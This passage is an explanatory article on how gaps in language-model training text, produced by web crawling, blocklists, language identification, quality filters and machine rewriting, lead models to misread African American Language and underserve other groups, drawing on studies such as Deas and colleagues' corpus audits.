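# Bias by omission: how gaps in training text make language models misread dialects, disability and culture

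## What bias by omission is, and how a language model is trained

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Bias by omission occurs when a model systematically fails a group of people because its training text is missing, scarce or unrepresentative, rather than because it learned a hostile claim. It affects speakers of dialects, disabled people and members of cultures that have left little writing on the web. Often the model misreads what a person means and answers as if they had meant something else.

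### One misreading: "She BEEN married"

African American Language (AAL) is the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use; some linguists call it AAVE or AAE. It has a stressed form of "been", which linguists write as BEEN or BIN, that is absent from Mainstream American English, the standard variety that studies compare dialects with. When used with a state or an ongoing action, stressed BEEN means that it began long ago and still continues. "She BEEN married" means that she married a long time ago and is still married. In *Rachel Jeantel’s language in the Zimmerman trial*, the linguist John Rickford (2013) explains that a witness in court who was "BIN paying attention" had been doing so for a long time and had not stopped. With a completed action, stressed BEEN means that the whole event happened long ago, as in "She BEEN died".

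*Investigation of the Effect of Contextual Factors on BIN Production in AAE* points out that both varieties also share an ordinary, unstressed "been", as in "She has been married". A listener who knows only this shared word is likely to hear "She's been married" with the "'s" missing. In mainstream English, that sentence usually suggests a marriage that has ended. Because every word is familiar and the sentence makes sense, the listener has no warning that they have understood nearly the opposite of what was meant.

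Rickford wrote a survey question to detect this error. One person asks whether a woman is married, another answers "She BIN married", and the respondent says whether she is married now. Mai Kuha (2000) quotes the question in *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation*, a mailing-list exchange, and reports setting it as homework for an English grammar class in which 37 of the 40 students were white. Kuha had already taught the class the rule for stressed BEEN, but 14 students answered that the woman was no longer married. Another contributor objected that "married" can name an act as well as a state, and that a reader who misses the stress will misread the sentence anyway. Kuha replied that the opening question, "Is she married?", plainly asks about a state. The exercise was informal and had no comparison group of AAL speakers, so it doesn't give a good estimate of how common the error is, but it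 does show that some people still make the error after being taught the rule.

Ordinary spelling does not show stress, so a model that receives "she been married" as text has to infer from the surrounding sentences which "been" the writer meant. It can do that only if its training text contained enough similar sentences.

Rickford (2013), in *Understanding across varieties of English*, could cite very little research on how well outsiders understand AAL beyond single words and features. One of the narrower studies, a 1976 survey of 35 Black and 35 white people, covered the names of two gestures of annoyance. Rickford and Rickford (2000), in *The Vocabulary and Pronunciation of Spoken Soul*, report that 94% of the Black respondents and 11% of the white respondents knew "cut-eye", while 69% and 3% knew "suck-teeth". Taylor Jones and colleagues later tested understanding of full utterances among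 Philadelphia court reporters, whose certificates required at least 95% accuracy. The reporters transcribed 59.5% of the AAL utterances correctly and paraphrased only 33% correctly, as King and Rickford (2023) recount in *Language on Trial*.

In *Language and linguistics on trial*, Rickford and King (2016) describe errors in a police transcript of a call from jail. The transcriber wrote "They done tore that room up" as "They just tore that room up", and "I'm fitna be admitted", which means that the speaker is about to be admitted, as "I'm fit to be admitted". In each case the transcriber replaced an unfamiliar form with the nearest familiar one and produced a fluent English sentence that the speaker had not said. A system that learns from examples can fail in the same way and for the same reason, though these human errors don't prove that it does.

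### Omission and prejudice

Bias by omission is easy to confuse with stated prejudice and covert prejudice. A model shows stated prejudice when it produces demeaning statements about a group. It shows covert prejudice when it rates a speaker less favourably because of their dialect, without mentioning the group. Bias by omission can occur without either, as when a model misreads the grammar of "She BEEN married" and takes the woman to be divorced.

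In real life, unfamiliarity with a dialect mixes with other causes of misjudgment. The witness in Rickford's courtroom example was Rachel Jeantel, who testified for the prosecution when George Zimmerman stood trial in 2013 for killing Trayvon Martin. One juror later said that Jeantel was not credible and had used phrases the juror had never heard before. Rickford and King attributed the jury's response to unfamiliarity with the dialect, to Jeantel's underbite and voice quality, and to attitudes, including racism. More exposure to AAL would have helped with the unfamiliarity but might have done little about the attitudes.

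Experiments can sometimes separate these causes. King and Rickford describe work by the linguist Donald Rubin, who played listeners the same recorded voice with a picture of either a white or an Asian face. The face changed how understandable listeners rated the speech. Since the sound was identical, lack of exposure to an accent cannot explain the difference. Researchers apply the same logic to language models in paired tests. They give a model the same content in two forms, such as two dialects, and compare the results.

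### How a language model is trained

Developers build a model in stages, and an omission can enter or persist at any of them. The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather a corpus, a body of text that today comes largely from the web, and a program splits it into tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words and unusual spellings tend to be split into several. At each position in the corpus, the model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

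The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln p, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 4.61 nats if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to lower the average loss over the corpus. Every token counts equally in that average, so a kind of text that makes up one ten-thousandth of the corpus has about one ten-thousandth of the weight. A model can therefore predict such text poorly and still have a very low average loss.

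Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions like it. Developers turn the base model into a usable assistant by fine-tuning, which covers all later training on smaller, chosen data. Some of that data is example answers for the model to imitate. Fine-tuning can also repeat the prediction task of pretraining on a narrower body of text, such as medical records or customer-service transcripts.

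Another part of fine-tuning is preference training. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual set-up, the difference between two scores stands for the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

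Equal scores mean people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance that they prefer A. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, so the reward model stands in for human judgement, including judgement about what a user meant. The reward model is normally built from a pretrained language model, so it can have the same gaps as the model whose answers it scores.

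### Three kinds of gap

In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) define a variety of language as a population of texts, distinguished by who produces them (dialect), in what setting (register) and when (period). A corpus is a sample, good or bad, from such a population, and a model trained on it is a model of whatever variety the sample represents, whether or not its developers have identified that variety. If developers set out to model American English but collect mostly the writing of highly educated, middle-class white people from the big coastal cities, they will get a good model of how those people write, mislabelled as "American English". On this view, bias by omission is a mismatch between the variety a model is supposed to cover and the one its corpus contains.

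The simplest mismatch is scarcity, where the corpus contains too little text from the group. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve pretraining corpora and found that African American Language (AAL) was underrepresented in all of them compared with the US population.

Their larger contribution is to examine the quality of the text as well as its quantity. By quality they mean how faithfully a text represents the language and culture of native speakers. A corpus can contain a fair amount of text that looks like AAL and still misrepresent it. Deas and colleagues found corporate social media posts in an AAL-like style, as well as hip hop lyrics. The lyrics are real AAL and an important part of Black culture, but artists write them to perform, often in a heightened style, and pretraining does not label them as songs rather than conversation. A model trained on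 a dialect mainly through songs and advertisements learns a skewed version of how its speakers talk to a doctor or a landlord.

The remaining kind of gap is outsider text, where people outside a group wrote most of the corpus's text about it or imitated its language. For this reason, Deas and colleagues count AAL written by non-native speakers as low-quality representation. Even accurate, useful outsider text can leave this gap. A linguist's article on stressed BEEN, for example, explains the form in mainstream English and quotes only a few examples. The same gap arises for disabled people when clinicians and relatives write most of the text about them.

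The three gaps would probably make a model misread "She BEEN married" in different ways. If examples are scarce, it reads BEEN as the ordinary "been". If it learns from caricatures, it may learn that the word adds flavour but miss how it changes the time of the event. A model trained on text by outsiders may define stressed BEEN correctly when a user asks about it, then misread it when a user writes it, much like Kuha's students, who had the rule in front of them.

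### A working test

A failure counts as bias by omission if more and better text from the group would remove it. To test this for stressed BEEN, one could add many ordinary conversations in which AAL speakers use the form and the context makes its meaning plain, then train the model again and ask whether the woman is married now. If the model's answer changes from no to yes, missing text was the cause. Adding another million song lyrics might not correct the misreading, because it would increase the amount of text without improving its quality.

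Researchers have run something close to this test on a small scale. Grieve and colleagues cite work on hate-speech detection in which researchers gave existing models further training on what amounted to a target dialect, and detection improved. Pretraining a large model twice, with one ingredient changed, costs far too much for most researchers. So for the biggest systems, the conclusion that omission caused a bias generally rests on smaller experiments, or on a correlation between how much text a group has in the corpus and how well the model serves it.

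The test can also mislead. A failure that persists after good new text is added is not necessarily prejudice, since fine-tuning may have trained the model not to use information it learned earlier. And added text might reduce some prejudice. Grieve and colleagues argue that models portray certain groups badly partly because those groups have had no chance to portray themselves in the training data, and that a wider range of dialects would bring in a wider range of viewpoints. This remains a conjecture, because theirs is a position paper that illustrates the point with hypothetical models. But if they are right, new text could make a model less likely to repeat a demeaning claim it learned from its corpus, and someone relying on the test alone would misclassify that failure as omission. The definition therefore also requires that the failure not consist of repeating a hostile claim.

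### Worse service and demeaning portrayal

The kinds of bias above differ in their cause. Researchers also sort bias by the harm it does, usually separating bias that serves a group worse from bias that portrays it badly. There are many such classifications, with overlapping labels, and Blodgett and colleagues (2020) are a common reference for them. Grieve and colleagues use the terms "quality-of-service harms" and "stereotyping harms", which they credit to Crawford (2017), Dev and colleagues (2022) and others.

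Worse service harms the person using the model. Grieve and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on American English, which would probably misinterpret a British user's "boot" (the trunk of a car) or "underground" (the subway). The British user gets a worse tool than an American does, but is not insulted. Demeaning portrayal can also harm people who never use the system. If a model tends to describe an ethnic group in unflattering terms, it does so whoever is asking, and everyone who reads the output sees that description.

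Scarce training text mostly leads to worse service, but caricature in the training text can cause both worse service and demeaning portrayal. A model trained on caricatures of AAL can misunderstand AAL speakers and, when asked to write like one, produce the caricature. Attempts to fix a bad portrayal can also create an omission. Grieve and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues (2021) on models that developers had "detoxified" after pretraining to stop them from producing abuse. These models tended to write less about the groups that the abuse had targeted, whether the text was abusive or not.

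## How communities drop out of the training text

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected monthly by an automatic crawler. Developers then discard most of it. According to the counts in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), C4, the corpus behind the language model T5, kept about a ninth of the tokens in one month's English pages. One program checks that a page is in English, another looks for banned words, and classifiers may then score the page for toxicity or quality. Some developers now also have a language model rewrite pages before training on them. Each step has a reasonable purpose, but at each one some people lose more of their writing than others.

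### How much African American Language is left

Deas and colleagues measured how much AAL remained in twelve open corpora. They labelled every document in eight of them and a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest. In RedPajama, 0.007% of documents were labelled AAL, or about one in 15,000. In C4 the share was 0.07%, and it would have been 0.11% without the list of banned words. RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool from which other developers can select, had the highest share at 0.18%. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, had 0.0009%. Deas and colleagues included it as a baseline because they expected it to contain almost no everyday language.

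More than 30 million people, roughly a tenth of the US population, speak AAL, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). But their share of the population isn't directly comparable to AAL's share of documents, because many AAL speakers write mainstream English at work and school. Even a complete copy of the web would contain less AAL than a headcount suggests. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between the two shares this explains.

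The shares also depend on an automatic classifier that makes many mistakes. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) introduced the classifier. Its developers matched the locations of tweets with census figures on race, and the classifier learned which words go with which neighbourhoods. It gives each document a probability of being African American, Hispanic, white or other English. Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAL if African American was the most likely category.

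Three native speakers of African American Language (AAL) with a background in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4 to check a classifier's AAL labels. They found AAL features in 44.7% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it gave more than 0.9, so the classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the texts it mislabeled as AAL were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which share vocabulary with AAL tweets but contain no AAL grammar.

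The judges saw only texts that the classifier gave at least a 0.5 probability of being AAL. About 60,000 C4 documents meet that threshold. They make up a fifth of the documents counted as AAL, and nobody has checked the rest. The classifier probably also misses some AAL, such as a character's dialogue in a story told in mainstream English, so the published shares are rough estimates. Comparing two versions of one corpus is safer because the same errors affect both, but a filter that removed rap fan sites would still appear to have removed AAL.

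### Who writes on the web, and what the crawler finds

Some of the loss happens before developers filter the text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, reviewed research on who writes the sources that developers value most. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men, few live in rural areas, and a small number write most of the content. In 2018 racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. Another common source, OpenWebText, collects pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men. One per cent of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, and the largest contributors are news outlets such as the BBC and the *Guardian*.

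Some countries are also underrepresented in training text. Dodge and colleagues looked up where a sample of 175,000 C4 pages were hosted and found 51.3% of them in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A Nigerian business may rent a server in Virginia, so these figures overstate the imbalance among writers by an unknown amount. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compared matching American and British forms in six pretraining corpora and found the American forms more common in all six, even though British English is a standard variety with a huge written record.

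A dialect that people speak more than they write has a further disadvantage, because conversation is rare on the web. *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that conversational dialogue makes up less than 2.7% of internet text. Deas and colleagues tried to trace the sources of C4's AAL-labelled documents by matching their addresses against a list of 99,015 popular websites, but only 5% matched. Most of those came from entertainment sites, which carry song lyrics, and many others came from technology sites, a category that includes social media and forums. A crawler therefore finds AAL in song lyrics or online banter far more often than in ordinary conversation.

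### Language identification

A developer building an English corpus filters out other languages with a program that estimates the probability that a page is in English. Such programs can mistake dialect for a foreign language. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* tested a popular one, langid.py, on tweets. The program classified 13.2% of the tweets aligned with African American neighbourhoods as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. The researchers then read 300 of the rejected tweets, from this and other runs, and found only three clearly in another language. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), the same program labelled two example messages in AAL as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

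*Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) shows how a language identification program can mistake an English tweet for another language. The program weighs short runs of letters. The "nna" in "finna" ("about to") counts towards Irish Gaelic, and the "ao" at the end of "lmao" counts towards Portuguese. Two or three such words can outweigh the rest of the tweet.

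The loss may be smaller for web pages, which are longer than tweets and give the program more evidence. It also depends on the cutoff that developers choose. C4 kept only pages with at least a 0.99 probability of being English, while several later corpora used a cutoff of 0.5. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, tested its cutoff of 0.5 on a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries, and every English document passed. The test gives no figure for AAL because the collection sorts English by country, but it suggests that a permissive cutoff avoids much of the loss.

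*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whole web pages. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran the site and where, and then ran ten common filters on another page from the same site. Most of the language identifiers gave their lowest scores to pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but full of local names, which the programs misidentified as foreign words. Others were bilingual, with the same text in English and Chinese, for example. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for topic and page length. It may be larger in practice, because they had to start from pages that one identifier had already classified as English.

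### Word blocklists

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) distinguishes filters that remove text defined as bad from filters that keep only text defined as good. Blocklists are the simplest filters of the first kind. C4's developers discarded every page that contained even one word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms. The list's compilers had originally made it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

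Removing a whole page for one word is imprecise. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed about 8% of C4's documents but 21% of its tokens. The discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers sorted 100,000 discarded pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

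Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage. The rest were the kind of text the list was meant to catch.

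The effect on dialect was larger. The list removed 42% of the documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English. Deas and colleagues' later counts for C4 imply a somewhat smaller loss of African American English, about 37%. Both estimates rely on the same unreliable classifier, but the human judges also found more African American English in the discarded texts than in the kept ones, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

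Deas and colleagues also used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL, and all of them became rarer after the blocklist was applied. The absence of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering, but it fell much further than others and no longer ranked first. The filtered training text therefore contains less AAL, with its grammatical features in the wrong proportions.

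One defence of blocklists is that they remove harmful text, including text that harms AAL speakers, and the evidence partly supports this. Deas and colleagues asked their three judges whether each text reinforced a stereotype of AAL or its speakers, and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to produce. Stereotyping and inappropriate texts were both less common in C4 with the blocklist than without it. But the judges hardly agreed with one another, so this improvement is based on differing impressions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes.

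Plenty of harmful text also got through. The judges still rated 24.5% of the AAL texts in filtered C4 as stereotyping and 28.9% as inappropriate, often because the writer had avoided the list with asterisks or a spelling like "fuk". *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found a similar gap across C4 as a whole. A word list flagged 0.01% of its documents as toxic, while a trained classifier found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75%. The classifier will have made mistakes too, but a blocklist clearly removes words more reliably than it removes hostility. It also doesn't account for who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and they recommend against using blocklists on web text.

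Some developers block whole websites instead of words. The adult-content filter for the corpus described in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) started from a list of about 3.7 million addresses that schools use to control internet access. The list includes pornography sites, but also several social networks, because people may post adult material on them. Blocking a social network for that reason also blocks everything else its users write there.

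### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a whole sentence or page instead of matching single words, so in principle it can take context into account. But it learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, so it can pick up the labellers' misreadings of dialect. In Deas and colleagues' tests, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma was among the filters that scored AAL pages worse than mainstream ones.

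Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured whose mentions are removed when training text is filtered. They took five samples of Common Crawl, linked the people named in them to a database of 10.8 million individuals, and applied seven filters. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions. One of them, also used for Dolma, removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. The C4 word list, applied to single sentences, removed 4.2% of mentions for these women and 2.3% for these men. Part of the difference between women and men came from mentions of pornographic actresses, which a developer might want to remove. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged as harmful.

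The study covers only people famous enough to be in the database, and it counts whom a text is about, not who wrote it. It still gives a sense of the scale of the losses. Quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, and toxicity classifiers removed far fewer.

### Quality filters

Developers usually build a quality filter by choosing writing they admire, such as Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, and training a classifier to tell it apart from random web pages. The classifier scores new pages by how closely they resemble that writing, and the filter removes those with low scores. OpenAI used this kind of filter to build the corpus for GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

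Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers suited the purpose because they are all the same kind of writing and each has a known location. Papers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest on its own. The average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local house prices or each 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

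Subject matter had a much stronger influence. Among opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points, and doubling its length raised the score by about 9.

The filter was poor at identifying quality in any ordinary sense. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in its scores between reliable and unreliable news outlets. When it scored essays from a test of English as a foreign language, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored worse than non-fiction. The filter mostly recognised the topics and genres of its reference texts.

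Lucy and colleagues found the same pattern with more filters and more kinds of writers. Classifiers trained on Reddit links or Wikipedia's references gave high scores to news sites. One classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and Reddit links put a third of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth of its scores and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia gave particularly low scores to pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". Pages by people in less prestigious jobs tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

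Lucy and colleagues expected filters to favour organisations, which can pay editors, over individuals, who write more casually, but nearly every filter did the reverse. One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, partly because company websites contain many short, repetitive product listings. These filters therefore don't single out personal writing, although the GPT-3 filter scores it slightly lower.

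Deas and colleagues tested how 16 filters score AAL, including language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, quality classifiers and language models prompted to rate a page. They took equal numbers of AAL and mainstream pages from RedPajama-v2 and compared the average scores. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages a lower average score, which makes those pages more likely to be discarded.

That result has two weaknesses. Deas and colleagues chose pages that the dialect classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL, but in C4 the human judges had confirmed fewer than a third of such texts as AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAL" pages were lists of artists and search terms, which a good filter ought to reject. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter, and some filters penalise short pages in any dialect. Oddly, two of the three filters that did not favour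 mainstream English were trained on Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues' results suggest this may be because Wikipedia-trained classifiers give high scores to pages about music and bands.

A second experiment used text of known origin: 11,787 transcribed passages of AAL conversation, 10,000 hip hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than either the lyrics or the tweets. This result is encouraging because conversation is the most representative of the three. But such transcripts are scarce online, and Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

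Quality filters are harder than blocklists to defend on the grounds that they remove harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked what happened to sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, and found that two quality filters kept them more often than sentences in general. A filter based on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the harmful sentences, compared with 85% of all sentences. A filter based on OpenWebText kept 69% of the harmful sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences.

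It is hard to say how far this applies to the newest commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now seldom publish their filters. For ten of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude, the reports contain nothing about filtering for harmful content.

### Text about disability

Searches turned up no audit of these filters that covers disability. Dodge and colleagues looked for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted people by gender and origin, and Lucy and colleagues sorted websites by topic, occupation and place.

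Filters probably remove some text by or about disabled people. C4's blocklist discarded some medical pages, and a frank page about sex after a spinal injury would almost certainly contain a listed word. Some toxicity classifiers rate sentences as more toxic when they merely mention a disability. The GPT-3 filter gives lower scores to first-person writing, which is how disabled people would normally describe their own lives. But most filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, which could favour a disabled blogger over a clinic. Without a count, it is unclear whether the removed text is mainly by disabled people or about them.

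### The African American Language that gets through

Text that passes every step can still be a caricature. Deas and colleagues searched C4's AAL-labelled documents for eight-token sequences that also appear in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. About 12% of the documents contained at least one, compared with nearly 15% before blocklist filtering. These are minimum figures, because no collection includes every song and the search misses respelled or censored lines.

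The judges also thought that 51% of the filtered C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. They agreed fairly well on this, with a score of 0.62 on the scale above. About 70% of the doubtful texts did not look as if a human had written them. The others included forum posts that overdid the dialect and corporate posts such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

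Other varieties can also be mistaken for AAL. One text labelled AAL was a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAL but uses them differently. Combining the judges' two findings shows that only about a fifth of the texts they checked both contained AAL features and seemed to come from a native speaker. C4 therefore contains very little AAL that represents how its speakers normally talk or write.

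### Machine rewriting

In the newest step, a language model rewrites web pages before training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the two main forms. In one, the model restates a page in clearer, denser prose. In the other, it turns the page into questions and answers, so that the model trained on them learns early the format it will use as an assistant.

Developers do this because it improves benchmark results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tried corpora in which between 10% and 90% of the tokens were synthetic. All of them produced better benchmark results than ordinary web text, and the best had 60% to 80%. The same study concludes that original web text is still essential for linguistic variety. *BeyondWeb* found that rewriting good pages works better than rewriting poor ones. A developer who acts on that finding will first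 select pages with a quality filter, and rewriting will then multiply whatever the filter kept.

Rewriting seems to narrow the language. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counted the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in equal numbers of documents. Raw web text had more than every kind of synthetic text, though the best rewriting method came close once the researchers adjusted for length. The count is a crude measure, because a corpus could lose an entire dialect with little effect on it if the dialect was already rare.

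Two other studies suggest what would happen to AAL. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six open-weight models real AAL tweets and compared two continuations of each, one in AAL and one in mainstream English. All six models leaned towards the mainstream version. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The preference was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody". A model with this preference would probably standardise a page it was asked to improve.

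In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three leading commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite 300 personal narratives. The study did not test dialect. All three models used "I" and similar words less often than the original writers, and used longer words and more elaborate punctuation. They did this even when the prompt asked only for a rewrite and did not mention improvement. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice made the changes about a third smaller but did not reverse them.

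People's use of language models may also be changing the training text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites a study of Reddit in which language model use was associated with a loss of the stylistic cues that once revealed a writer's background. Future crawls will collect those posts. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose the rare parts of the original data first, and AAL is rare in these corpora.

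All of this evidence is indirect. Searches found no study that ran AAL pages through a rephrasing pipeline and counted how many of the dialect's features remained.

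## How scarce text turns into misreading inside the model

Training lowers a model's average loss over the corpus, and that average is a weighted sum:

average loss = sum over all groups of (group's share of the tokens × loss on that group's text)

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine recent base models the same problems in AAL and in mainstream English, and found that the loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on the AAL versions. If AAL made up 0.01% of the tokens in a corpus, a share in the range that Deas and colleagues found for documents, halving this gap through further training would lower the average loss by 0.0001 × 0.28, or 0.000028 nats per token. Improving the other 99.99% of the text by 0.000028 nats per token would lower the average just as much, and no user would notice that improvement.

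Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) described this problem in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, years before chatbots became common. They also showed how it can compound when a developer retrains a system on data from its users. Badly served users leave, their share of the data shrinks, and the next version serves them worse.

To test this, the researchers built simple autocomplete systems from tweets associated with African American and white users, mixed in proportions from 10% to 90%. A thousand paid online workers copied out tweets with the help of these systems and reported whether they would keep using them. The researchers used the answers to simulate repeated retraining. When training gave extra weight to badly predicted text instead of minimizing the average error, median satisfaction among the simulated AAL users rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5,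 and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both methods started from the same tweets, so averaging itself accounted for part of the harm. However, the systems were primitive and predicted each word only from the one before it.

The small share of African American Language (AAL) in training text matters because real models have limited capacity and training time, and because AAL uses many of the same words as mainstream English with different meanings. A model with unlimited capacity and training time would eventually learn AAL as well as anything else, because every improvement on AAL slightly lowers the model's average prediction error.

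### Limited capacity

Gu, Lyu and colleagues studied limited capacity directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They wrote biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, mixed them into ordinary web text and trained small models from scratch. Because the people did not exist, a model could know a birthplace only by memorising it from the biographies.

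Learning jumped once the biographies' share of the training text passed a threshold. A model with 410 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) memorised almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, and about 80% of them at 40%. More training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20%, a smaller model still scored near zero after training on each one about 3,000 times.

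Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of fixed size. Each unit of capacity goes wherever it lowers the average loss most. The biographies get none until capacity lowers the loss more there than on web text, and then they get most of what they need. This implies that training on fewer biographies can raise accuracy, which sounds paradoxical but held up in the experiments. When the researchers threw away half the biographies and repeated the others more often to keep the biographies' total share constant, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%.

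The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as a power of its size:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / (model size)^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.15, close to the 1.28 they predicted. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend in three families of published models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was.

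These thresholds don't carry over directly to dialects. Knowing one invented birthplace doesn't help a model predict the next, so it has to memorise each separately. A grammatical rule applies to an unlimited number of sentences, so each example helps the model with all the others. Learning AAL grammar should take much less text than learning a list of arbitrary facts of the same size. Individual words and customs, such as the gesture called "suck-teeth", are more like the facts in the biographies.

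### What a model can borrow from mainstream English

AAL shares most of its words and much of its grammar with mainstream English, so a model can apply some of what it learned from mainstream English to AAL. Researchers can most easily study how far this transfer goes by using rare constructions in mainstream English, because they can remove those constructions from a corpus and train the model again.

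In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which put "a" before a plural. They trained small models on 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a person might encounter than to the size of a commercial corpus. Only about 0.02% of the utterances contained the construction. To pass a test item, a model had to rate the correct phrase above four scrambled or incomplete versions, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. The models passed about 70% of the items. Models trained without the 2,448 examples the researchers could detect still passed 47%.

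The models had apparently generalised from more common phrases. When the researchers also removed sentences like "a few days is all we need", which treat a plural as a single unit, the models rated the unseen construction as less likely. The models also learned more from varied examples than from repetitive ones. That is a bad sign for a dialect that appears in the corpus largely as song lyrics, because lyrics repeat lines and circulate in many copies.

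This test covered only form. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested both form and meaning with "let alone", an even rarer construction that occurred fewer than 300 times in a similar corpus. The sentence "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier. Small models learned where "let alone" can and cannot appear, scoring between 88% and 99% on three grammatical rules. On questions that in effect asked which crate was heavier, they scored 4.9%, below the 25% that guessing would give.

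OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same question, so models can learn the meaning from text. But we can't tell from this score how many examples it needed, because GPT-4.1 differs from the small models in size, training data and fine-tuning, and the researchers prompted it with the question instead of comparing probabilities. "Let alone" is also standard English, which every corpus filter is designed to keep.

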